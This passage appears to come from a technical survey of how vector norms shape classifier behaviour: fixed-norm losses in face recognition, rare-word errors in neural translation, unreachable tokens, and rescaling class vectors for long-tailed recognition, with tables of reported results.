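Ranjan and colleagues' remedy, L2-softmax, fixes the norm of every feature during training. The network divides each feature by its norm and multiplies the result by a constant, α, before computing the scores and the softmax loss. The class vectors keep their own norms. The network can no longer lower the loss on a clear photograph by lengthening its feature, so it has to turn the feature towards the right class vector and away from the others. Cosine similarity, which is used to compare people not seen in training, also depends only on direction. It divides by the norms anyway, so the extra step is unnecessary after training.

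Rescaling all features to the same length gives more weight to photographs with short features, although it was expected to give good and bad photographs similar attention. A small sideways change turns a short feature through a larger angle than a long one, so the training signal that reaches the feature before rescaling is inversely proportional to its norm. If two features with norms of 10 and 50 point in the same direction, the shorter one gets a correction five times as large. *Additive Margin Softmax for Face Verification* compares the effect to methods that pick out hard examples for training, and warns that the corrections could become dangerously large for very short features.

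If the constant α is too small, the loss stays high however well the network does. With α = 1, class vectors of norm 1 and 13,403 people, a feature that points exactly at the right class vector and at right angles to the others gives the correct person a probability of only about 0.02%. When Ranjan and colleagues tried α = 1, accuracy on Labeled Faces in the Wild (LFW), a standard test, was only 86.37%.

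They derived a lower bound on α from an idealised case. Suppose there are four people, the features have two entries, and the four class vectors have norm 1 and point up, down, left and right. A feature of norm α points exactly at its own class vector. Its score is α for the right person, 0 for the two people at right angles and −α for the person opposite, so the probability of the right answer is

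p = e^α / (e^α + 2 + e^−α)

The last term is tiny and can be dropped. With C people instead of four, and all but one of the wrong people at right angles, the formula becomes

p = e^α / (e^α + C − 2)

Multiplying out gives p(C − 2) = (1 − p)e^α, and therefore

α = log( p(C − 2) / (1 − p) )

For 13,403 people and a target probability of 0.9, the bound is log(0.9 × 13,401 / 0.1) = log(120,609), or about 11.7. In *CosFace*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2018) derived a slightly different bound for a loss that also fixes the class vectors' norms. Their bound is 11.7 for these numbers too.

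The derivation needs all the class vectors to be at least 90 degrees apart, which is possible only if there are at most twice as many people as entries in the feature. A 512-entry feature therefore allows at most 1,024 people, far fewer than the 13,403 here. This may not matter much, because random directions in 512 dimensions are nearly perpendicular. The assumption that a feature points exactly at its class vector is probably a bigger problem. If real features reached a cosine of only 0.7 with their class vectors, the required α would be 11.7 / 0.7, or about 17.

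### How much accuracy improved

Ranjan and colleagues trained the same network on a small set of 0.5 million images of 13,403 people and a large set of 3.7 million images of 58,207 people. This table gives the results on IJB-A, as the percentage of same-person pairs that the system accepts when its threshold lets through one in 10,000 pairs of different people:

| Training loss | Small training set | Large training set |
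|---|---|---|
| ordinary softmax | 55.3 | 73.0 |
| L2-softmax, α = 8 | 25.7 | – |
| L2-softmax, α = 12 | 62.0 | – |
| L2-softmax, α = 16 | 73.4 | – |
| L2-softmax, α = 24 | 74.4 | – |
| L2-softmax, α = 30 | – | 77.5 |
| L2-softmax, α = 50 | – | 83.2 |
| L2-softmax, α learned in training | 69.8 | 83.2 |

On the small set, an α below the bound did much worse than ordinary softmax, and results levelled off from about 16. On the large set the bound is 13.2, but the best results needed an α of 40 or more, and Ranjan and colleagues concede that the bound is of little use there. When α was learned, it came out high. They think this is because raising α lowers the loss on easy images, just as lengthening their features would, and so loosens the constraint.

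On LFW, L2-softmax raised accuracy from 98.1% to 99.28% with the small training set and from 99.0% to 99.6% with the large one. LFW has only 6,000 pairs of photographs, so the first gain amounts to about 70 more pairs classified correctly. A different network trained on the small set made 40% fewer errors with L2-softmax than without it. The gains on IJB-A are larger and more relevant, because its images are much worse.

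Zheng and colleagues reproduced the improvement with their own network, trained on 3.5 million images of about 31,000 people. L2-softmax with α = 30 raised accuracy from 98.47% to 99.55% on LFW, and from 56.36% to 72.22% on MegaFace, which tests finding the right person among a million distractors. The results depended heavily on α. With α = 10, which is below the bound for 31,000 people, their network did worse than ordinary softmax at the strictest threshold on IJB-A, and with α = 50 training failed.

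They also tested whether fixing the norm helps with poor photographs by shrinking test images and enlarging them again. L2-softmax did better than ordinary softmax at moderate reductions, but worse when the images were shrunk to one sixty-fourth of their pixels, or roughly 14 by 12.

Ring loss adds a penalty that grows with the square of the difference between each feature's norm and a target length, which the network also learns. This trains the network to produce features of similar length itself, instead of having a later step rescale them. Ring loss still improved on ordinary softmax at the most extreme reduction.

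### NormFace and the case for cosine similarity

Feng Wang and three co-authors published NormFace in the same year as L2-softmax. It normalises both the features and the class vectors, so training depends on cosine similarity, which the system also uses to compare strangers' faces. It multiplies the cosines by a scale, like α, that training can adjust.

NormFace also removed the norm, but its argument started from the geometry of the loss, whereas Ranjan and colleagues started from image quality. According to *Learning Inward Scaled Hypersphere Embedding* (2018), NormFace showed that the softmax function always pushes well-separated features towards larger norms. The features of each class then form a long streak running out from the origin. Yuan and colleagues describe their proof about correctly classified images as similar to NormFace's.

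It is hard to tell how much NormFace's normalisation improved accuracy. *Additive Margin Softmax for Face Verification* reports that ordinary softmax found the right person on MegaFace 45.26% of the time and NormFace 65.03%, but the softmax network had 20 layers and the NormFace network 28. The NormFace network had also started from a model already trained with another improved loss, and that model scored 63.38%. NormFace improved on that by less than two percentage points. On a stricter version of the LFW test, where the system may wrongly accept only one in 10,000 pairs of different people, it improved on the starting model by about five points, from 83.30% to 88.15%.

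The same paper tested its loss with and without normalised features, keeping the class vectors normalised in both cases. Normalising the features raised accuracy from 70.71% to 72.47% on MegaFace, which has many poor images. It lowered accuracy from 87.58% to 84.82% on LFW, which has cleaner images, in a test of identifying known people while rejecting strangers. Letting the norm vary during training can therefore help with clear photographs.

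### Discarding a measure of quality

Yuan and colleagues used almost the same proof to argue for increasing the norm rather than removing it. They added a penalty on short features to the loss, applied only to images that the network classifies correctly. On handwritten digits, with a deliberately simple network, the average norm rose from 317 to 489 and accuracy from 88.62% to 89.44%. Their tests used digits and everyday objects from classes that the network had seen in training, where a wider gap between class scores is useful. These results don't show that longer features would help a network compare faces of people it hasn't seen.

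In face recognition, fixing the norm quickly became common. Hill and colleagues, including several of the people who first reported the link between norm and quality, used a network trained with every feature's norm fixed at 50. They tested it on images rendered from laser scans of 140 heads, in five poses and two kinds of lighting. Differences in pose and lighting still produced separate peaks in the cosine similarities between pictures of the same person, so the direction of a feature depended on the conditions of the picture. The images were sharp and unobstructed, so the experiment shows little about blur or covered faces.

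Fixing the norm in the loss also left recognition systems without an obvious measure of quality. In *Crystal Loss and Quality Pooling for Unconstrained Face Verification and Recognition*, Ranjan, Bansal and colleagues (2018) renamed L2-softmax "Crystal Loss" and repeated the argument that an ordinary softmax network's norms reflect quality. They needed a quality score to give clear frames more weight when combining the frames of a video and to lower the similarity of pairs in which both images are poor. As the score, they used a separate face detector's confidence that the picture contained a face.

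The feature still has its own norm before rescaling, and later losses use that norm again. *MagFace*, for example, adjusts the margin for each photograph according to the norm of its feature.

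## Machine translation, 2017–2020: rare words lose to frequent ones

Unlike most face recognition systems, a translation system still uses its class vectors (the output vectors of words) after training, so their lengths can affect which words it outputs. In 2017, Nguyen and Chiang argued that short output vectors were one reason neural translation systems got rare words wrong.

They give the example of an Uzbek sentence in which the American scientist Anthony Fauci says that many problems remain. Their baseline system attributed the remark to "James Chan". Its three best candidates for the surname were "Chan", "Fauci" and "Jenner", which all occur in the training text in connection with immunologists. Margaret Chan used to run the World Health Organization, and Edward Jenner invented the smallpox vaccine. "Chan" was more common in the training text than "Fauci", and "James" was more common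 than "Anthony" or "Margaret".

### How the decoder scores "Chan" and "Fauci"

The system's encoder turns each word of the source sentence into a vector, and its decoder writes the translation one word at a time. At each step the decoder takes a weighted average of the source vectors and combines it with its record of what it has written so far to produce a single feature, the context vector. It then scores each candidate word in the usual way, multiplying the norms of the context vector and the word's embedding by the cosine between them and adding the bias.

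The context vector had a norm of 19.5 where the surname belonged. The last column below shows the scores recomputed with every output vector set to a norm of 5.

| Word | Norm | Cosine | Bias | Score | Score with norm 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chan | 5.25 | 0.144 | −1.53 | 13.2 | 12.5 |
| Fauci | 4.69 | 0.154 | −1.35 | 12.8 | 13.7 |
| Jenner | 5.23 | 0.120 | −1.59 | 10.7 | 10.1 |

Both the cosine and the bias favour "Fauci", the correct name. Its cosine is 7% larger than that of "Chan", but the vector for "Chan" is 12% longer, which makes "Chan" about one and a half times as probable as "Fauci". With equal norms, "Fauci" would be about three times as probable as "Chan".

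This calculation shows that length decided the choice in this model. It doesn't show what a model trained with equal norms would do, because that model would learn different angles. When Nguyen and Chiang trained one, it produced "American scientist UNK UNK", where UNK replaces any word too rare to have its own vector, in this case one that occurs fewer than five times in the training text. They call this arguably better than "James Chan", which seems fair, since a reader can at least see that a name is missing.

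To see how general the pattern was, Nguyen and Chiang sorted the vocabulary by frequency and plotted the norms in groups of 256 words. The norm generally rose with frequency, except among the most frequent words. Skip-gram's input vectors follow a roughly similar curve, but Nguyen and Chiang measured output vectors, and the training was different. The bias showed the opposite trend, which is odd because it would be the simplest place to store a word's overall frequency. They suspect that the model uses the norm for this instead and makes it too large, since the norm's effect, unlike the bias's, depends on the context. Their plot can't show why rare words get short vectors, which researchers later studied in language models.

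### Fixing the norms

Their remedy, called fixnorm, rescales every output vector and every context vector to the same length r, during training as well as afterwards. The score becomes

score = r² × cosine + bias

so a frequent word can no longer win by having a longer vector.

They measured the effect with BLEU, the usual automatic score for translations, which compares a system's output with a human reference translation. BLEU computes the share of the output's single words that also occur in the reference, then does the same for runs of two, three and four words. The score is the geometric mean of these four shares, lowered if the output is too short and usually multiplied by 100.

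Suppose the reference is "says American scientist Anthony Fauci" and the system writes "says American scientist Anthony Chan". The shares of the system's one-, two-, three- and four-word sequences that match the reference are 4/5, 3/4, 2/3 and 1/2. Their product is 0.2, and the fourth root of 0.2 is 0.67, so one wrong word out of five lowers the BLEU score from 100 to 67. In practice, the counts cover a whole test set. A wrong name lowers the score no more than any other wrong word in the same position, even though it may matter far more to a reader. A correct paraphrase also lowers the score.

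Translation quality depends heavily on r. On Turkish, BLEU on the tuning data was 13.6 with r = 3, 16.1 with r = 5 and 14.4 with r = 7. With r = 3 the model couldn't fit even its training data well, and with r = 7 it fitted the training data best but translated new sentences worse than with r = 5. In this formula, r² plays the role of the constant α in L2-softmax. Ranjan and colleagues' lower bound for α is about 11.7 for the 13,300 English words in the Turkish system. r² is 9 when r = 3, which is below the bound, and 25 when r = 5. The bound ignores biases, so it's only a rough guide here.

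Nguyen and Chiang tested fixnorm on nine data sets. Their baseline has tied vectors for the target language. Moses is an older system that translates by looking up phrases instead of using a neural network. The first column gives the amount of training text in the target language, in millions of words.

| Translation | Words (millions) | Baseline | Fixnorm | Fixnorm and lexical module | Moses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
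| Tamil–English | 0.1 | 11.1 | 14.0 | 15.3 | 10.5 |
| Urdu–English | 0.2 | 10.7 | 12.0 | 13.0 | 14.6 |
| Hausa–English | 0.8 | 16.6 | 20.0 | 21.5 | 22.2 |
| Turkish–English | 1.1 | 12.6 | 16.4 | 19.1 | 18.1 |
| Uzbek–English | 1.9 | 15.7 | 18.2 | 19.3 | 17.2 |
| Hungarian–English | 2.3 | 23.0 | 24.0 | 25.3 | 21.3 |
| English–Vietnamese | 2.6 | 25.3 | 26.8 | 27.0 | 26.7 |
| English–Japanese (BTEC) | 5.0 | 53.7 | 52.9 | 51.3 | 46.8 |
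| English–Japanese (KFTT) | 8.0 | 24.5 | 26.1 | 26.2 | 21.7 |

Fixnorm gained between 1.0 and 3.8 points on eight of the nine datasets. On BTEC it lost 0.8 points, which is not statistically significant because the test set is small. Fixnorm also corrected some serious errors. It correctly placed an aid conference in Kenya and reported 34 deaths in India, where the baseline had Myanmar and 700 deaths.

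Most of the gain came from fixing the length of the context vector, not the lengths of the word vectors. On the Turkish tuning data, the baseline scored 13.8. Fixing only the norms of the output vectors gave 14.2, and fixing the norm of the context vector as well gave 16.1. The Hungarian scores were 26.5, 27.1 and 28.8. Nguyen and Chiang's explanation, which may be right, is that a long context vector sharpens the probabilities and so lets frequent words dominate rare ones more strongly. Giving all word vectors the same length, the correction suggested by the Chan example, added only about half a point in each test.

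### What the lexical module added

A context vector mixes information about the source word with information about its surroundings, so it can point towards any word that would suit the sentence, even if nothing in the source corresponds to it. Nguyen and Chiang added a small network, the lexical module, which uses only the source words the decoder is currently attending to and gives each candidate a second score. They fixed the norms in this network too. The module added between 1.0 and 2.7 points for the six languages translated into English, but almost nothing for Vietnamese and the KFTT set.

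With the module, the system finally wrote "Anthony Fauci". Here r is 3.5, so a cosine of 1 would be worth 12.25 points. The table gives the points that each part adds to a candidate's score:

| Candidate | Points from context vector | Points from lexical module | Bias | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fauci | 6.39 | 9.33 | −8.71 | 7.0 |
| UNK | 6.93 | −0.11 | −1.25 | 5.6 |
| Chan | 6.69 | 1.84 | −8.73 | −0.2 |

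Even with all the norms equal, the context vector is slightly closer to "Chan" than to "Fauci", and the model chooses "Fauci" only because of the lexical module. The model also still encodes word frequency, now in the bias. UNK is a common token because it stands in for many rare words, and its bias is more than 7 points higher than that of either surname.

### Words that can never come first

A short vector can put a word at a disadvantage, and *Stolen Probability* (Demeter, Kimmel and Downey, 2020) showed that the positions of the other vectors can even make it impossible for the word to be the model's first choice in any context.

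The proof uses the convex hull, the smallest convex shape that contains a set of points. In an invented example with four words and no biases, three words have the vectors (4, 0), (0, 4) and (−4, −4), which form a triangle. The fourth, a rare word, has the vector (1.5, 1.5), which lies inside the triangle. A context vector of (1, 1) points in the same direction as the rare word, yet the rare word scores 3 and the first two words score 4 each, so the rare word gets a probability of about 16%. Lengthening the context vector to (5, 5) changes these scores to 15, 20 and 20, and the rare word's probability falls to 0.3%.

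No other context vector would let the rare word win either. Any point inside the triangle is a weighted average of the corners, so its score is the same weighted average of the corners' scores. An average can't be higher than the highest score in it, so in every context at least one other word is at least as probable, and the rare word's probability stays below 50%.

The result depends on the word's position relative to the others, and length is only part of that. If the rare word's vector were (2.5, 2.5), its norm would still be smaller than the other three (3.5 against 4 or more), but it would lie outside their triangle and have a probability of 99% in the context (5, 5). Fixnorm would also let the word score highest in some contexts, apart from any effect of the biases, because no point on a sphere lies inside the hull of other points on the same sphere.

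Demeter and colleagues looked for such words in two kinds of small language model, AWD-LSTM and a mixture of softmaxes (MoS), trained on a standard sample of Wikipedia text. Finding the exact hull took too long in more than ten dimensions, so they used an approximate method. In a test, it missed about a third of interior words but almost never misidentified a word as interior. It found between about 2,000 and 6,200 interior words per model. They recorded the highest probability the model ever gave each word on the training text, then averaged the 500 highest values in each group. The last column comes from a trigram model, which uses counts of three-word sequences and has no vectors.

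| Model | Entries per vector | Other words | Interior words | Trigram model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AWD-LSTM | 50 | 44.3% | 0.004% | 20.7% |
| AWD-LSTM | 200 | 99.0% | 0.113% | 12.5% |
| MoS | 50 | 76.5% | 0.4% | 16.8% |
| MoS | 200 | 97.3% | 40.0% | 30.9% |

The interior words tended to have short vectors, but length alone doesn't explain their low probabilities. Among words of similar norm in the MoS model with 100 entries per vector, the interior words reached a probability of 1.4% on average, compared with 4.1% for the others.

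The overall damage was small. Demeter and colleagues mixed in the trigram model wherever an interior word seemed likely, which cut the perplexity of the interior words on new text from 646 to 307. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely words the model is choosing between, so lower is better. Perplexity for the whole text fell only from 67.4 to 67.0. In the table, the effect also fades in the MoS model as the vectors get more entries, and practical models already had more than 200 at the time.

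*Low-Rank Softmax Can Have Unargmaxable Classes in Theory but Rarely in Practice* (Grivas, Bogoychev and Lopez, 2022) checked 150 public models with an exact method that also handles biases. For each token, the method either finds a context vector that gives the token the highest score or proves that the token is unreachable, meaning no such vector exists. None of the seven language models, which included BERT and GPT-2, had an unreachable token, but 13 of the 143 translation models did, all from one collection of 32. The unreachable tokens were rare and mostly single characters or garbled text. Only two were recognisable word stems, and the models could write those words in other ways. *Why do Nearest Neighbor Language Models Work?* (2023) found no unreachable words in two more Transformer language models.

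I would treat the strict version of the problem as a curiosity of small models. Grivas and colleagues caution, however, that their method shows only that some context vector would make a token win. Producing that vector may be very hard for a network, and in some models the search for one took thousands of steps for rare tokens.

### What subword units and Transformers changed

Two developments soon made the 2017 system look dated. The first was subword units. A system can split rare words into pieces that occur more often, instead of storing a vector for every whole word. It can then write "Fauci" from fragments and rarely needs a placeholder. When Nguyen and Chiang tried this on Turkish, their baseline rose from 12.6 to 19.3, a much bigger gain than fixnorm had brought, though on Hausa fixnorm had helped more. Fixnorm still added 0.9 to 3.7 points on top of subword units, including 2.5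 on English–German, which has far more training text. Adding the lexical module there cut the gain to 0.7.

The second was the Transformer, which replaced the recurrent networks of 2017 and is the basis of today's language models. With Transformers and subword units, fixnorm helped much less. *Transformers without Tears* (Nguyen and Salazar, 2019) tested it on five language pairs with little training text. Fixnorm raised BLEU by about 0.3 points on average, and only the Arabic–English gain was clearly significant. On English–German, a Transformer scored 27.57 with fixnorm and a related change to its internal layers, and 27.58 without them.

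Rare tokens still had shorter vectors. *On Long-Tailed Phenomena in Neural Machine Translation* (Raunak, Dalmia and colleagues, 2020) reports a rank correlation of 0.43 between a token's norm and its frequency in a German–English Transformer. The model was also worse at producing rare tokens. When the German sentences were split into three equal groups by average token frequency, BLEU was 38.6 for the group with the most common tokens, 34.1 for the middle group and 33.0 for the group with the rarest. Partly shrinking the long vectors after training, a method called τ-normalisation, raised BLEU by half a point or less on most language pairs.

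They offer a second reason for the difficulty. Rare tokens' vectors tend to lie in a different region from those of common tokens with similar meanings, so they point in the wrong direction as well as being short. If so, equalising lengths could not fully solve the problem, which would explain the small gains in Transformers.

Other measurements from those years also show that systems translated rare words poorly. In *Frequency-Aware Contrastive Learning for Neural Machine Translation* (2021), a Chinese–English Transformer scored 50.1 on test sentences with few rare words, 43.9 on a middle group and 39.3 on sentences with many. Sentences with many rare words may be harder for other reasons, such as technical subject matter. *Token-level Adaptive Training for Neural Machine Translation* (2020) avoids that problem by counting the tokens in the output, and reports that a Transformer produced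 more common tokens and fewer rare ones than the human translations of the same sentences.

A good system should give rare words a low probability most of the time, but the criticism is that translation systems make it too low even where the rare word is correct. *On the Inference Calibration of Neural Machine Translation* (2020) provides evidence of this. The systems underestimated the probability of rare tokens, and more training data reduced the error.

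With repeated training, a preference for common word forms can eliminate rare ones entirely. *Losing our Tail, Again* (2025) describes an earlier translation experiment in which the French feminine plural "présidentes" disappeared after several rounds.

### Large language models and rare words, 2025–2026

Most of the systems above were built only to translate, but general-purpose language models now do much of the translation. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) reports on the 2025 edition of WMT, the main annual competition in machine translation. It compares 60 systems, including language models and popular online translators, on texts chosen to be difficult. *UvA-MT's Participation in the WMT26 General Translation Shared Task* (Wu, Troshin and colleagues, 2026) describes an entry for the 2026 edition in which language models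 write a pool of candidate translations and then vote on pairs of them. In such a system, a word that narrowly loses in one candidate may still appear in another.

Vocabulary seems to have become richer. Kong and Macken (2025) found that language models used more varied words than dedicated translation systems when translating into Chinese, although a classifier could still almost perfectly distinguish both kinds of translation from text originally written in Chinese.

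Names are still a common source of errors. Lee, Ryu and colleagues (2025), in *CHILL at SemEval-2025 Task 2*, found that a language model given the correct form of a name didn't always use it, so they had the model check and revise its own translation.

Rare words are also still harder for language models to translate from. *SLoW* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2025) added dictionary entries to the prompt for only the rarest words in each text, and compared this with adding entries for words that changed when the model translated the text and then translated it back. Choosing by rarity worked better for 88 of 100 languages when a small Llama model translated from English, and for 75 when GPT-4o-mini did. In *Adam's Law* (2026), models translated a sentence better when it was rephrased in more common words.

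In the most detailed recent test, *Evaluating LLM-Based Translation of a Low-Resource Technical Language* (Zainaldin, Pattison and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro translated 20 passages by the Greek physician Galen into English, and specialists marked every error. The average score was 95.2 out of 100 for a treatise on the qualities of bodies and 79.9 for a book of drug recipes. Most of the difference came from two recipe passages, which averaged 33.8, while the other eight recipe passages averaged 91.4. More than 40% of the words in those two passages were rare, meaning that they occurred fewer than 50 times in a 10-million-word collection of ancient Greek.

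Across the ten recipe passages, the correlation between the share of rare words and the score was −0.97. Without the two worst passages, it was −0.71, just short of statistical significance with eight passages. So there is strong evidence that these models fail when rare words are very dense, but weaker evidence that a few more rare words make a translation slightly worse. The models are from 2025, and stronger ones have appeared since.

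Short output vectors probably didn't cause these failures. The Greek words were rare, but the English words needed to translate them often weren't. For example, the models mistranslated *elelisphakos*, which means "sage" and which specialists translate without difficulty.

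## Classes with few training examples, 2017–2020: low-norm class vectors

When a classifier of people or objects is trained on many photographs of some classes and few of others, the classes with few photographs tend to get shorter vectors, as rare words do in a translation system. If the classifier still uses those vectors after training, it will tend to mistake a rarely photographed person or object for a common one.

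### How length moves the boundary between two classes

Suppose a classifier without biases has a common class with the vector (2, 0) and a rare class with the vector (0, 1). The vectors are at right angles and have norms of 2 and 1. For a feature of norm 1 at an angle θ from the common class's vector, the scores are

common class: 2 × cos θ, rare class: sin θ

The scores are equal when tan θ = 2, at about 63°. Features in the 63° nearest the common class's vector are therefore assigned to the common class, and those in the remaining 27° to the rare class. A feature at 50° is closer in direction to the rare class, but it scores 1.29 for the common class and 0.77 for the rare one. The feature's own length doesn't affect the boundary.

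Classes that look alike have vectors closer together, which puts the rare class at a greater disadvantage. If the two vectors are 60° apart, the boundary falls exactly on the rare class's vector. At any smaller angle, the classifier assigns to the common class even a feature that points in the same direction as the rare class's vector.

### People with one photograph

A face recognition system that only has to recognise a fixed set of people, such as the celebrities in a search engine's pictures, can keep its class vectors. In *One-shot Face Recognition by Promoting Underrepresented Classes*, Guo and Zhang (2017) built a classifier for 21,000 people, with 50 to 100 training photographs for each of 20,000 people and one for each of the other 1,000. They trained the feature network on the larger group and then trained a classifier for everyone on top of that network.

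Guo and Zhang repeated each single photograph 100 times to compensate for the imbalance. The 1,000 people with one photograph each still got much shorter class vectors than the rest, so the difference isn't due only to the number of updates. Guo and Zhang attribute it to the lack of variety. One photograph is a single point in feature space, while 50 photographs of a person spread over an area, and the classifier learns to assign that person a larger region.

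The test measured coverage, the share of photographs the system could name with its confidence threshold set so that 99% of the names it gave were correct. With the ordinary softmax loss, coverage was 100% for the 20,000 people and 25.65% for the 1,000.

Their remedy adds a penalty to the loss:

loss = softmax loss + (mean of ‖w‖² over the 1,000 people − mean of ‖w‖² over the 20,000 people)²

Here w is a person's class vector. If all the short vectors had a norm of 1 and all the long ones a norm of 2, the penalty would be (1 − 4)² = 9. Training treats the average squared norm for the 20,000 as a fixed target, so the penalty lengthens the short vectors without shortening the long ones.

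They also changed how they trained the feature network, adding a term that rewards a feature for pointing in the same direction as its class vector. The table gives the coverage for the 1,000 people, in per cent, at two levels of precision:

| Training | 99% of names correct | 99.9% of names correct |
|---|---|---|
| ordinary softmax loss | 25.65 | 0.89 |
| penalty on all long class vectors | 32.58 | 2.11 |
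| penalty on any difference in norm | 32.56 | 5.18 |
| feature term only | 62.55 | 11.13 |
| norm term only | 77.48 | 47.53 |
| feature term and norm term | 94.89 | 83.60 |

With both terms, the system could name about 19,000 of the 20,000 test photographs of these people, up from about 5,100. Its top-1 accuracy on the other people (how often the right person scored highest) stayed at 99.8%. The norm term alone produced three quarters of the increase in photographs named.

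The third row is puzzling because the penalty that pulls all the norms towards the same value gained only seven points. If short vectors were the main problem, it should have worked nearly as well as the norm term. Guo and Zhang don't explain this or show the norms the penalty produced, so it may have failed to equalise them. Training can also change the directions of the class vectors while it lengthens them, so the experiment can't separate the effects of length and direction.

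### Changing the lengths after training

Kang, Xie and colleagues (2019), in *Decoupling Representation and Classifier for Long-Tailed Recognition*, ran a cleaner test because they rescaled trained class vectors without changing their directions. They used three long-tailed photograph collections. ImageNet-LT has 1,000 classes, mostly objects and animals, with 5 to 1,280 training photographs each. Places-LT has 365 kinds of scene, with 5 to 4,980 each, and iNaturalist 2018 has 8,142 species. The test sets give every class equal weight.

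After ordinary training, classes with more photographs had longer vectors. Kang and colleagues then froze the feature network and retrained only the classifier, showing it every class equally often. The norms came out almost equal, with those of the rarest classes slightly larger. This suggested a shortcut that needs no retraining, which they called τ-normalisation:

new vector = w / ‖w‖^τ

The new norm is the old one raised to the power 1 − τ. Setting τ to 0 changes nothing, and setting it to 1 gives every vector a norm of 1, much like fixnorm but applied only after training. For the two vectors at right angles, the boundary moves like this:

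| τ | Norms | Angle from common class to boundary | Angle left for rare class |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 and 1 | 63° | 27° |
| 0.5 | 1.41 and 1 | 55° | 35° |
| 0.7 | 1.23 and 1 | 51° | 39° |
| 1 | 1 and 1 | 45° | 45° |

Kang and colleagues chose τ separately for each collection, using validation photographs. The next table gives accuracy in per cent before and after the change, with classes grouped by their number of training photographs:

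| Collection | τ | Over 100 | 20 to 100 | Under 20 | All classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-LT | 0.7 | 65.9 → 59.1 | 37.5 → 46.9 | 7.7 → 30.7 | 44.4 → 49.4 |
| iNaturalist 2018 | 0.3 | 72.2 → 65.6 | 63.0 → 65.3 | 57.2 → 65.9 | 61.7 → 65.6 |
| Places-LT | 0.8 | 45.7 → 37.8 | 27.3 → 40.7 | 8.2 → 31.8 | 30.2 → 37.9 |

Accuracy on the rarest classes quadrupled on ImageNet-LT, but accuracy on the common classes fell by seven or eight percentage points on every dataset. Overall accuracy rose only because the tests count each class equally. The same change could make a system worse in an application where common objects appear more often.

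Another comparison, on ImageNet-LT, supports the idea that the main fault was the length of the class vectors. Retraining the whole classifier, which could change both directions and lengths, gave 49.6% accuracy. Keeping the directions fixed and learning one scaling factor per class gave 49.9%. Retraining the feature network along with the classifier gave 46.3%. Kang and colleagues concluded that unbalanced data may do little harm to the features and that most of the damage is in the classifier.

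### Applying the correction to translation

Raunak and colleagues tried τ-normalisation on nine language pairs, with the small gains described earlier. On German–English, BLEU rose from 32.15 to 32.62 with τ = 0.2 and to 32.48 with τ = 0.4. On English–French, it fell from 34.40 to 34.30 with τ = 0.2 and to 33.70 with τ = 0.4. One likely reason τ-normalisation helped less than with photographs is that translation test text is as skewed as the training text. A preference for common tokens is therefore usually right in translation, but it lowers scores on Kang and colleagues' tests.

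They also tried focal loss, a method from object detection that makes training concentrate on examples the model is unsure about. If p is the probability the model gives the right token, the softmax loss is −log p and the focal loss is −(1 − p)^γ log p. The mildest version, with γ = 1, lowered BLEU on seven of the nine pairs. It raised BLEU on Belarusian–English from 3.56 to 4.01, but that system had only about 4,500 training sentences and barely worked either way.

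Raunak and colleagues blame the way a translation system searches for its output, keeping several partial translations and extending the most probable ones. In the finished German–English translations, about 40% of the tokens had a probability below 0.75 when the system chose them, so the search relies on tokens the model is unsure of. Focal loss pushes the model towards near-certainty, which leaves the search fewer alternatives.

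They therefore proposed the reverse, anti-focal loss, which is −(1 + αp)^γ log p with a positive α. The ordinary softmax loss is 4.85 times as high for a token with probability 0.6 as for one with probability 0.9. With γ = 1, this ratio is 19.4 for focal loss and 4.1 for anti-focal loss with α = 1, so anti-focal loss puts less relative weight on uncertain tokens.

Anti-focal loss raised the German–English BLEU score to 33.17, and adding τ-normalisation with τ = 0.2 raised it to 33.41. With the better of two settings for each method, anti-focal loss beat τ-normalisation on eight of the nine language pairs. Raunak and colleagues report that it helped most on sentences with the rarest tokens, but the middle group's BLEU score rose slightly more (1.0 points against 0.8). The loss does not adjust for norms or token frequency, so its advantage suggests that short vectors were a minor part of the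 problem in translation.

### What longer vectors can't repair

Rescaling a class vector multiplies its score by a positive number, which can't turn a negative score into a positive one. If a rare class scores −1 and a common class scores 2, no rescaling will let the rare class win. Menon, Jayasumana and colleagues (2020), in *Long-Tail Learning via Logit Adjustment*, make this objection to τ-normalisation and recommend adding to the scores instead:

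adjusted score = score − log(the class's share of the training set)

A classifier trained with the softmax loss estimates the probability of each class for a given photograph, and that estimate depends partly on how common the class was in training. Dividing the probability by the class's share of the training set removes this effect, and is equivalent to subtracting the logarithm of that share from the class's score. If a common class with a score of 2 made up 50% of the training set and a rare class with a score of −1 made up 1%, their adjusted scores are about 2.7 and 3.6, so the rare class now ranks higher.

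In practice, the adjusted scores had at most a small advantage over a well-chosen τ. On iNaturalist, the error rate averaged over classes was 38.66% without any correction, 34.10% with the best τ and 33.98% with the adjusted scores. On ImageNet-LT, the best τ did slightly better, with 49.37% against 49.66%. But a badly chosen τ could be worse than no correction. Making all the norms equal raised the iNaturalist error to 48.05%, so some of the difference in norm was useful.

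Menon and colleagues also found that the link between norm and class size depends on the optimiser, the rule that uses the gradients of the loss to update the parameters. They used CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, sets of tiny photographs in 10 and 100 classes, cut down so that the largest class had 100 times as many photographs as the smallest. Under stochastic gradient descent with momentum, which Kang and colleagues also used, larger classes had longer vectors. Under Adam, which scales each parameter's change according to the size of its recent gradients, the norms either didn't depend on class size or were smaller for larger classes.

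The two optimisers gave similar error rates when every class counted equally. A classifier can therefore do badly on rare classes without giving them short vectors, and τ-normalisation won't help it. But Adam doesn't always remove the link between frequency and norm, since Raunak and colleagues trained their Transformers with Adam and rare tokens still had shorter vectors.

The directions of the class vectors can also be wrong. Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *A Strong Balanced-Softmax Classifier-Retraining Baseline for Long-Tailed Recognition*, used a classifier that scores classes by cosine similarity, which ignores norms. They first trained it with Balanced Softmax, a loss that corrects for class size in the scores, then froze the features and retrained the classifier with equal numbers of photographs per class. Accuracy on the rarest classes rose by 5.15 points on CIFAR-100,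 6.92 on ImageNet-LT and 9.78 on Places-LT, though overall accuracy fell on ImageNet-LT. These gains must have come from changes in the directions. Kang and colleagues, by contrast, had gained nothing from letting the directions change.

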